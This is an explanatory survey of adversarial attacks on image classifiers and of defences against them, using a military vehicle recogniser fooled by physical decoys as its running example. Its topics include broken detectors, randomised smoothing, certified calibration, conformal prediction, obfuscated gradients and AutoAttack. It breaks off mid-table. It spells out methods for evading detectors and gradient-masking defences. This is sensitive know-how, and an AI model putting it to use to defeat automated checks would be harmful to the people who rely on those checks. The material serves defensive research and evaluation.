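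Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second network trained to recognise altered pictures, and the others looked for unusual statistics or checked the effect of blurring or randomising the input. Carlini and Wagner considered an adversary who doesn't know that a detector exists, a white-box adversary who knows everything about the classifier and detector, and one who knows how the defenders trained the detector but has to develop the attack on a substitute.

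Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade detection. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

One of these detectors is a network that reads handwritten digits, retrained with an extra class for altered pictures. It caught 98.5% of new altered pictures from an adversary who didn't know about the extra class. But when Carlini and Wagner ran their usual search on the retrained network, aiming for one of the ten digits, it always succeeded. The average change to the picture was only about 10% larger than for the original network, 2.26 compared with 2.05.

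Another detector was a separate network that output a positive number for altered pictures and a negative one for ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier by adding its output as an extra logit, scaled to exceed all the other logits when the detector flagged a picture and to fall below the largest one when it didn't. Any picture that the merged network labels as the target digit therefore gets past both the classifier and the detector, and the search for such pictures again succeeded every time. They warn that an obvious but badly scaled search objective often fails, which makes a weak detector look strong.

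Newer detectors have also done badly. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tested the neighbour-spacing and class-distance detectors that Obadinma and colleagues later used against calibration attacks. They set each threshold so that 99% of correctly classified ordinary pictures passed, then measured the error rate on attacked pictures that passed. When attacks changed CIFAR-10 pictures by up to about 8 brightness levels, the error rate was 99.0% for neighbour spacing and 94.1% for class distance.

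Kalita and Singh attacked their own agreement score too. Their adversary tries to change the answer while keeping the new answer stable under the six harmless changes. A weight sets how much the search prioritizes stability.

| Allowed change | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the answer | AUROC for spotting attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4 levels | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
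| 4 levels | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8 levels | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8 levels | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8 levels | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that this adversary can fool the network or evade the check, but rarely both. The rows with a weight of 5 support this, since nearly all of the undetected pictures still got their original answer. The rows with a weight of 1 are less reassuring, because 70% to 86% of the attacks succeeded while detection fell to 0.67. Among the attacked pictures, agreement was still usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87. They tried only one such search objective and do not claim that the check is robust. Someone building a single decoy could also make many attempts and keep one that passes the check.

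### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting an altered picture is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it seems. In this proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject. For a fixed distance e, it is robust on a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance e of x, either gives the correct label or rejects.

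Now suppose an adversary changes x into x̂, at a distance of at most e/2. A new classifier, which never rejects, can use the detector to find the right label:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the pictures within e/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use that picture's label.

The label must be correct, for the following reasons:

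1. The search always finds something, because x is within e/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
2. Call the picture it finds x′. It is within e/2 of x̂, which is within e/2 of x, so x′ is within e of x.
3. Within e of x, the detector accepts a picture only if it labels it correctly. So the label of x′ is the true label of x. The same holds for x̂ if the detector accepted it in the first place.

The new classifier is therefore robust at e/2 on every picture where the detector was robust at e. Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

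Conversely, a classifier that is robust within e/2 of a picture x can be turned into a detector that accepts no wrong label within e of x. The detector rejects any picture that has a differently labelled picture within e/2 of it. If it accepted a wrong label for some x̂ within e of x, then every picture within e/2 of x̂ would have that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within e/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this can't happen.

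This lets us check claims about detectors against the much better tested record of robust classifiers. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8 brightness levels would give a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 levels, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One was reported to reach 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Another was reported to detect most attacks on handwritten digits within a distance of 8.9. That is much further than the average digit is from the nearest picture of a different digit, so an adversary could replace one digit with another. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

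The proof doesn't show that any of these claims is false. Step 2 of the construction is a search that nobody can carry out in practice. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, and if each may move by up to 4 levels either way, there are about 9^3,072 pictures to check. A slow classifier could still be far more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts it, because current methods seem to be short of data rather than computing power. Adversarial training already classifies every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly under attack but still fails on new pictures, and the construction uses no more data than the detector did.

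The proof also requires a distance measure under which two steps of e/2 never move an input by more than e. The usual measure of a sticker or patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property. A plywood launcher has no original picture to measure from, so the result can't be used to judge how hard it is to detect one.

### Teaching a network to be unsure

Stutz and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training, which rewards high confidence on altered pictures, gives the network no useful guidance beyond the perturbation budget, where confident mistakes can start at once. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to lose confidence as a picture moves in the direction of an attack. Half of the pictures in each training step stay unaltered. For the other half:

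1. Search within the budget ε for the change that raises the score of any wrong class as far as possible.
2. Let r be the largest change to any brightness value, and compute λ = (1 − r/ε)^10.
3. Train the network towards a mixture in which the correct label has weight λ and an equal score for every class has weight 1 − λ.

With ten classes, an unaltered picture has a target score of 1 for its true class. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35 and the target is 0.41. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is almost exactly 0.1, as it is for every other class. Beyond the budget, the network should keep giving all classes nearly equal scores, so a confidence threshold can reject altered pictures, including those altered in ways the training didn't cover.

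Stutz and colleagues chose the threshold so that 99% of correctly classified ordinary pictures passed. The table gives the percentage error rate among attacked pictures that passed. The last row instead gives the percentage of noise pictures that passed. The networks in the "ordinary" columns had standard adversarial training, with the same half-and-half mix, and could also reject pictures.

| Attack | House numbers: ordinary | House numbers: calibrated | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: calibrated |
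|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (about 8 levels) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Twice as large | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limited by Euclidean distance | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| At most 10 pixels changed | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Border of the picture replaced | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

The method helped most against attacks that neither network had trained on. It also reduced accuracy less on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where its error rate without rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for standard adversarial training and 8.3% for no adversarial training. However, a 52.2% error rate on accepted pictures is bad, and the calibrated network did slightly worse than the one with standard adversarial training against the attack that both had trained on. The perfect result on noise is encouraging, but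 noise was also the easy case for Hein and colleagues.

The results also depend on how thoroughly the network is attacked. On house numbers, the best single run of any attack gave an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst outcome for each picture over 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. The ordinary network's error rate rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger increase as a sign that their network is harder to attack, but it also means that a less thorough test would have made the network look much safer than it is.

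*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) later found a different weakness. It tested the method on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network rejected only 1.82% of ordinary pictures. If rejecting an altered picture counts as a success, it made no mistake that the attacks could find on 75.5% of test pictures. But for 99.3% of test pictures, a change of 0.02 or less could make the network reject. That is about five brightness levels out of 256, and a picture with so small a change should be easy to label.

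Rejections have drawbacks even when they prevent errors. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to step in. In the launcher case, an adversary who can alter the pictures could make changes too small to notice that cause the classifier to send nearly all of them to the analysts. This would take up as much of the analysts' time as false alarms do.

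Chen and colleagues therefore propose to count rejecting a slightly altered picture as an error, and to penalize rejection less as the change grows. They prove that this need not be much harder than allowing rejection without penalty. For two classes, a detector can be built from a classifier that never rejects by rejecting every input too close to its boundary. If rejecting altered pictures carries no penalty, the original classifier has to withstand changes half as large as the maximum the detector must handle, as in Tramèr's result. If the detector must also correctly label every picture altered by up to a tenth of that maximum, the original classifier has to withstand 55% of the maximum instead of 50%. On CIFAR-10, a training method based on this idea reduced the total penalty for errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under attacks designed to defeat it.

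## Guarantees that hold under attack

Testing a defence against attacks shows only that those attacks failed. Carlini and Wagner broke detectors that had passed their designers' own tests, and a better attack may break the defences that survive today. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated perturbation budget, including attacks not yet invented, can change the output by more than a stated amount.

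Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that exact checks had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that faster, more conservative checks had not worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. They instead built a new classifier from the network and proved a guarantee for the new classifier.

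### Randomised smoothing

The new classifier works by majority vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture. In each copy, add to every brightness value a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, where brightness runs from 0 to 1.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the same for the runner-up. The majority answer then stays the same for every altered picture within a Euclidean distance of

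R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as launchers, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

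The proof considers the worst network that fits these facts. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and 90% of the cloud lies in the region that the network labels "launcher". When the adversary alters the picture, the cloud moves with it. The region that loses copies fastest is bounded by a flat wall at right angles to the move. This wall must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre of the cloud to leave 90% of the copies on the launcher side. If the picture moves less than 0.64, the centre stays on that side, and so does more than half of the cloud. No other shape of region loses more copies, so the majority answer stays "launcher" whatever the network's internal structure. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise notes that the bound depends only on the probability, the noise level and the radius.

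Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they return the class and its radius. Otherwise they abstain. With 90,000 launcher votes out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.897, which lowers the radius from 0.64 to 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the bound is still slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

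The network has to recognise noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with the same amount of noise. The table gives their ImageNet results for the best σ at each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a radius at least that large.

| Radius | σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
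| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy because it hides more of the picture. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Giving an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. An adversary can make it abstain more often by altering the picture so that the top two classes get nearly equal shares of the votes.

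Measuring certified accuracy requires the true labels, which an operator in the field doesn't have. The radius shows only that the answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be equally stable.

### Certifying the confidence score

A majority vote discards the network's confidence. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the example of a two-class network that puts 95% of the noisy copies of an input in the same class, each with only 51% confidence. The certified radius is large even though the network is close to guessing. They plotted radius against softmax score for the networks Cohen and colleagues had trained and found hardly any correlation. Many ImageNet pictures had a low score and a large radius.

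Their remedy is to average the scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If the average score for a class is s, then after any change of size up to R the new average lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. *COLEP* (2024), which combines such bounds with logical rules about the classes, states them in this two-sided form. With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, an average score of 0.95 can fall to 0.874 or rise to 0.984, but no further. An operator who wants a launcher to stay above a threshold of 0.95 under such changes therefore needs an average score of at least 0.984 to begin with.

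The upper bound limits the attack that raises a truck's launcher score from 0.60 to get it past a threshold. To reach 0.95, the adversary must change the picture by at least

0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.60)) = 0.5 × (1.645 − 0.253) = 0.70

The average alone gives a pessimistic bound. Suppose every noisy copy scores exactly 0.55. The formula allows for a network that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so with σ = 0.5 it guarantees an average above one half only for changes smaller than 0.063. But a network that returns 0.55 everywhere would still average 0.55 after any change. Kumar and colleagues therefore also record how the scores are distributed. For each of several score levels, they estimate the share of copies above that level, apply the moving-wall argument to that share, and add up the results. This gave much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Higher-Order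 Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) extends this idea to models that predict a number, using the variance of the outputs as well as their average.

Kumar and colleagues point out that these guarantees don't make the underlying network calibrated. If a network gives decoys an average score of 0.98, the proof shows only that small changes to the picture won't lower that score much.

### Certifying calibration

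Bounds on single scores can be combined into a bound on the Brier score or ECE of a whole test set. Emde and colleagues do this for images with two certificates, one that fixes the predicted label and one that keeps the confidence between limits l and u. Since the labels can't change, an adversary can move the scores but can't turn a right answer into a wrong one.

The worst Brier score is easy to find. Every right answer drops to its l and every wrong answer rises to its u. The worst ECE is harder, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose there are two bins, from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1, and two answers:

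| Answer | Confidence | Certified range |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

Both answers start in the lower bin, where their errors partly cancel, and the ECE is 0.15. The changes that maximise the Brier score move the right answer's confidence to 0.60 and the wrong one's to 0.70, which leaves both in the lower bin and the ECE at 0.15. If the right answer's confidence rises to 0.75 instead, that answer moves to the upper bin, the errors no longer cancel, and the ECE is (0.25 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.475. The adversary therefore increases the ECE more here by raising confidence in the right answer than by lowering it.

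Emde and colleagues therefore treat the worst case as a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each picture and bin, one variable is 1 if the picture goes into that bin and 0 otherwise, and another gives its confidence there. The program maximises

(1/N) × Σ over bins of |Σ over pictures in the bin of (correct − confidence)|

where N is the number of pictures and "correct" is 1 or 0. Each picture must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both the bin and its certified range.

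The solver finds a high value but can't prove that it is the highest, so the result is called the approximate certified calibration error. The search may miss the true maximum, which makes the figure too low, and the certified ranges may be wider than any real attack can achieve, which makes it too high. The bound on the Brier score avoids the first problem because a formula gives the maximum directly.

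The table shows the approximate error of CIFAR-10 networks that had already been adversarially trained for use with smoothing. Each column gives the lowest error among networks within three percentage points of the best certified accuracy. The last two columns are for networks trained for ten more rounds, either in the same way or on images altered to raise the calibration error.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Original network | More of the same training | Training on calibration attacks |
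|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.517 | 0.471 |

These figures are too large to be much use to an operator. The worst-case error is already 0.27 at a radius of 0.20, which, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each brightness value by less than one level out of 256. The special training made a clear difference only at the largest radius, and about half of that improvement came from the additional training alone. On ImageNet, the special training lowered the error by only one or two percentage points.

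The bound also applies to the ECE measured on one test set, which is an estimate. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about ten million samples to estimate a classifier's true calibration error to within about 0.02, even without an adversary.

### CalCErt

Smoothing requires a network that works on noisy pictures and many runs per picture. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a method that works on an existing network as it is. Their bound for each confidence bin is the sum of three terms:

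gap under attack ≤ gap measured without an attack + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L × R

Here m is the number of answers in the bin and α is the accepted chance of error, set to 0.05 in the paper. The second term allows for chance variation in a small sample. In the third term, R is the largest allowed change to the picture and L is meant to be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that the confidence never changes by more than L times the size of the change to the picture. Answers close to the edge of a bin don't count, because an attack might push them into the next one.

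The second launcher recogniser from the section on calibration gave 60 answers at 0.95 confidence and had a calibration gap of 0.10. The chance term is √(3.69 / 120) = 0.175. With L = 1 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.10 + 0.175 + 0.10 = 0.375.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image datasets with four kinds of attack and random noise, all at R = 0.1. They measured the share of bins in which the actual gap stayed below the bound. For vision transformers, this share was between 0.90 and 0.99 on the eight datasets whose test images resembled the training images. Two simpler methods, which use the gap measured on altered images as the bound, mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

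Part of this success comes from loose bounds, which are hard to exceed. For the two smaller transformers, the bound and the actual gap differed by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. On the three sets where the test pictures differed from the training pictures, the share of cases in which the bound held was often around 0.6 for transformers and reached 0.93 at best. For the convolutional network ResNet-18, this share fell from at least 0.95 on familiar data to between 0.23 and 0.57. Under the two strongest attacks it was 0.23, slightly below the 0.27 of a simpler method.

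The bound is only an estimate, because L isn't a true Lipschitz constant. Fillioux and colleagues use the gradient of the confidence at the original picture, which is the slope at that one point. The slope may be much steeper a short distance away, and softmax makes this likely for confident answers. Suppose a two-class network gives launcher a logit 6 above truck, for a score of 0.998, and a change within the budget can make the two logits equal. The softmax curve is almost flat at the original picture, so extrapolating from the gradient gives a fall in the score of about 0.015. The score actually falls by 0.498, to 0.5.

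The chance term limits how far the accuracy in a sample can differ from the accuracy in the population it came from. It doesn't limit how much an attack can lower accuracy by turning right answers into wrong ones. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee accuracy under attack, and they call the work an exploratory first step. They also used one chance term for all bins because some bins held too few answers for a stable estimate, but those are the bins that need the largest allowance.

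### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence score with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose an operator accepts a 10% error rate and has 999 labelled pictures that played no part in training:

1. For each picture, compute 1 minus the score that the network gives the true class. A high value means that the network did badly on that picture.
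2. Sort the 999 values and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new picture, include every class for which 1 minus its score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.60, every class that scores at least 0.40 goes into the set. A picture with scores of 0.95 for launcher and 0.05 for truck gets the set {launcher}. A picture with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, which in practice is a form of abstention.

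The guarantee comes from ranking the new picture's value for its true class among the other 999. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, and in 900 of them the true class is in the set. This argument doesn't depend on the network being accurate or calibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets.

The guarantee holds on average over all pictures. If one vehicle in six is a launcher, the sets could leave out "launcher" for 60% of the launchers and still contain the true label 90% of the time.

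The counting argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 pictures are equally likely. An adversary breaks this assumption by choosing the last picture. For example, a truck might get a truck score of 0.45, high enough for the set to include its true label. The adversary alters the picture until that score is 0.39, which moves it past the 900th place in the ranking, and "truck" drops out of the set. If the adversary can do this to every picture, the sets will never contain the true label.

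### Making the sets robust

In 2021, Gendler and colleagues combined conformal prediction with smoothing to handle altered pictures. As *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes, the method averages the value from step 1 over noisy copies and converts the average into standard deviations with Φ⁻¹. A change of size ε can then move the result by at most ε/σ, so raising the threshold by ε/σ keeps the true label in the set. The original pictures must still be exchangeable, and *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that averaging over the noise preserves this.

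The table applies this to a threshold of 0.60 on the averaged values with σ = 0.5.

| Allowed change ε | New threshold | Lowest score that puts a class in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.774 | 0.226 |
| 0.50 | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| 0.70 | 0.951 | 0.049 |

With an allowed change of 0.70, even a picture with an average launcher score of 0.95 gets both labels. A set containing every label always includes the correct one but doesn't help identify it, so researchers compare these methods by the average size of their sets.

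The proof by Gendler and colleagues assumed that the average over the noise was known exactly, but in practice it has to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), Yan and colleagues found the guarantee invalid and repaired it with further safety margins, but the method then often produced trivially large sets. The paper proposes replacing the noise with software that computes limits on a network's outputs directly. This removes the need to choose a noise level and allows other measures of distance, but the software must be able to handle the network. The paper also describes a weaker guarantee by Ghosh and colleagues, which covers only a chosen proportion of randomly drawn changes. That suits sensor noise better than an adversary, who doesn't draw changes at random.

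Later work tries to reduce the computation needed and the size of the sets. The bounds in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* use more information about the noisy scores than their average, much as Kumar and colleagues did for confidence scores. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) derives the whole set from one yes-or-no certificate. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of each picture, which works because the distribution of the noisy scores also changes slowly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* looks for substitutes that take less computation than certificates, with a guarantee that holds on average over inputs instead of for each one.

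### Decoys outside the budget

All of these methods need a perturbation budget, and they can handle only small ones. A radius of 1.0 lets an adversary change 1,000 brightness values by 8 levels each, or 100 values by 25. The radius of 0.64 from the first example, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, is less than half a level per value. If a drainpipe on the back of a truck covers 300 pixels, each with three colour values, and changes every value by 100 levels, the pictures with and without the pipe are √900 × 100/255 = 11.8 apart, about four times the largest radius in the ImageNet table.

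Smoothing will still produce a certificate for the truck with the drainpipe. If the network labels 90% of the picture's noisy copies "launcher", smoothing returns "launcher" with a radius of 0.64. The proof is correct, but it shows that all pictures within that radius get the same wrong label. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes smoothing certificates as guarantees against additive changes, meaning numbers added to the pixels of a given picture. Photographing a plywood launcher involves no such change.

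Certifying a larger radius wouldn't solve this. A good decoy looks more like a real launcher than like the bare truck underneath, so a radius large enough to include the decoy, measured from the picture of the bare truck, would usually include a real launcher too. The certified recogniser would then have to call that launcher a truck.

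## How robustness to decoys is tested

No certificate covers a plywood launcher, so to find out whether a recogniser resists one, somebody has to build some and count the failures. The difficulty is that a weak attack and a strong defence produce the same result, which is a low count. A sound test therefore goes in this order:

1. State the threat model. For the launcher recogniser, it might be a crew with trucks, paint, pipes and plywood who can't read the recogniser's scores. The testers also have to define a failure. For an analyst who opens only high-scoring pictures, a failure is a truck that scores above 0.95 as a launcher, and a truck labelled "launcher" at 0.60 doesn't count.
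2. Attack adaptively, using everything there is to know about the defence. Testers may have weeks where an adversary has years, and full access makes up for some of that.
3. Report the worst case, because an adversary will use whatever works best.
4. Bound the statistical error, by working out how high the true failure rate could be after that many trials.

Most of what researchers know about the second step comes from attacks that make small changes to pixels. Testing these attacks takes few resources, and many people can repeat the tests.

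### Defences that hide the gradient

An adversary who has a network's weights can compute its gradient, which shows for each pixel how fast the score would rise or fall if that pixel got brighter. Most white-box attacks use the gradient to alter the image step by step. A defence can make the gradient useless to these attacks without making the network any harder to fool.

A recogniser might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before doing anything else. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a gradient-based search for decoys never leaves its starting picture. The testers record no successful attacks, but pictures that fool the recogniser may well exist within the limit on changes, because a change of 8 levels is enough to push any value over a rounding boundary.

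*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients, and a way round each. If the defence uses rounding or a similar step, the attacker runs the real defence to get the score but computes the gradient as if that step weren't there. This works because the rounded picture is close to the original. If the defence adds a random step, such as resizing the picture by a random amount, the gradient points somewhere different each time, so the attacker averages it over many random draws. If the defence passes the picture through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control, the attacker rewrites the problem to bypass that computation.

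"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obscuring the gradients that attackers use to find decoys. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat models the designers had chosen.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that a tester can check for:

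- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no budget at all sometimes fails. It never should, since the attacker could replace the truck with a photograph of a launcher.
- Random changes find failures that the search missed.

Any of these means that the attack is broken, whatever the state of the defence. Their absence proves much less.

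### Attacks built for one defence

By 2020 most designers knew that they had to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the recently published defences they examined, even though the designers had tried to test them this way.

Some of the original attacks had targeted only part of the defence. Others used a search objective that could improve without the attack getting closer to success, a fault Carlini and Wagner had warned of when they broke ten detectors. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack on the complete system and making it more complex only if it fails. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

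Adaptive testing of physical decoys means building a decoy, photographing it, reading the classifier's score, changing the decoy and trying again. If the builders never see the scores, the results hold only for adversaries who don't see them either.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Attacking each defence by hand takes skilled people a long time, and two teams may get different numbers for the same network. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a compromise called AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Three of them follow the gradient. The fourth changes random square patches of the image and uses only the network's output scores, so a defence can't stop it by spoiling the gradient.

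AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as robust only if all of them fail. Suppose one attack fools the network on 20 pictures out of 100 and another on 25, with 10 pictures in common. Together they fool it on 35. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

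The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The first four rows come from the leaderboard in late 2020. The last comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's networks with undefended ones.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
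|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Four published defences, 2019–2020 | 89.2–93.8% | 0.0–1.4% |
| Standard adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best network in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| MeanSparse, the leader in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.3% |

An unreliable test can hide a network's weakness, as the second row shows. The four networks there were presented as defences, two of them at established conferences, but they turned out to be about as easy to fool as a network with no defence.

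The leader's 75.3% is the highest figure in Bunzel's comparison, but the CIFAR-10 networks in it date from 2024 or earlier, so a newer one may do better. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first, which shares MeanSparse's underlying design. Either way, the attacks still succeed on about one in five of the pictures that the best network classifies correctly without an attack. Accuracy under attack is much lower on harder tasks. The defended networks in Bunzel's comparison average 32% on CIFAR-100, and 47% on ImageNet with changes of only 4 brightness levels.

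Defending a network also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel complains that papers on robustness rarely show this loss. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. MeanSparse is 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended network of any design.

A fixed set of attacks can only overestimate robustness, because a stronger attack may be found later. RobustBench therefore admits only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal search procedure, since AutoAttack is most likely to overestimate the robustness of other networks. Its organisers also accept adaptive evaluations from outsiders.

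Accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't answer the analyst's question, though, because it ignores the confidence score and covers only small changes to pixels.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers photograph 300 trucks with drainpipes on their backs and none scores above 0.95. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^300

A recogniser that fails on 1% of these trucks has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300 trials. One with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass, so after a pass the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

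The trials have to be independent. If the 300 photographs show ten trucks from thirty angles each, and the result depends mostly on the truck, the testers have closer to ten trials, and the bound is about 26%.

The bound also holds only for the kind of decoy tested, here trucks with drainpipes. If the testers divided their 300 trials equally among drainpipes, painted trucks and plywood launchers, the bound for each kind would rise to about 3%. The 1% bound would still hold for the mixture, but it would not apply to a crew that builds only plywood launchers.

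An adversary who makes 100 independent attempts against a recogniser with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts raise the chance to 95%. One success is enough if the adversary can tell which attempt worked.

Sampling error matters for the leaderboard too, though less. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so an accuracy of 75% is uncertain by just under a percentage point either way. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the pictures to save computing time, which doubles the uncertainty, and its figures were about half a point above the official ones. These errors are small compared with the effect of a stronger attack, which has often lowered a published result by ten points or more.

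### Reporting the worst kind of fake

People who test fingerprint and face readers have long dealt with decoys, such as a photograph held up to the camera or a silicone finger pressed onto the sensor. The system has to decide whether a live person is there. Testers call the use of such a decoy a presentation attack, and the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to measure a system's resistance to it.

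The standard uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as fakes. Both are necessary, because a system that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero but is useless. Suppliers often adjust the system until the APCER is at a fixed level, such as 5%, and then report the BPCER.

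Testers must calculate the APCER separately for each "species" of fake, meaning fakes made by the same method, such as silicone fingers from one recipe. They then report the highest rate among species that take similar skill, time and equipment to make.

The reason is easy to see with invented results for three kinds of launcher decoy.

| Decoy | Tested | Scored above 0.95 as launchers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
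| Painted truck | 300 | 0 | 0% |
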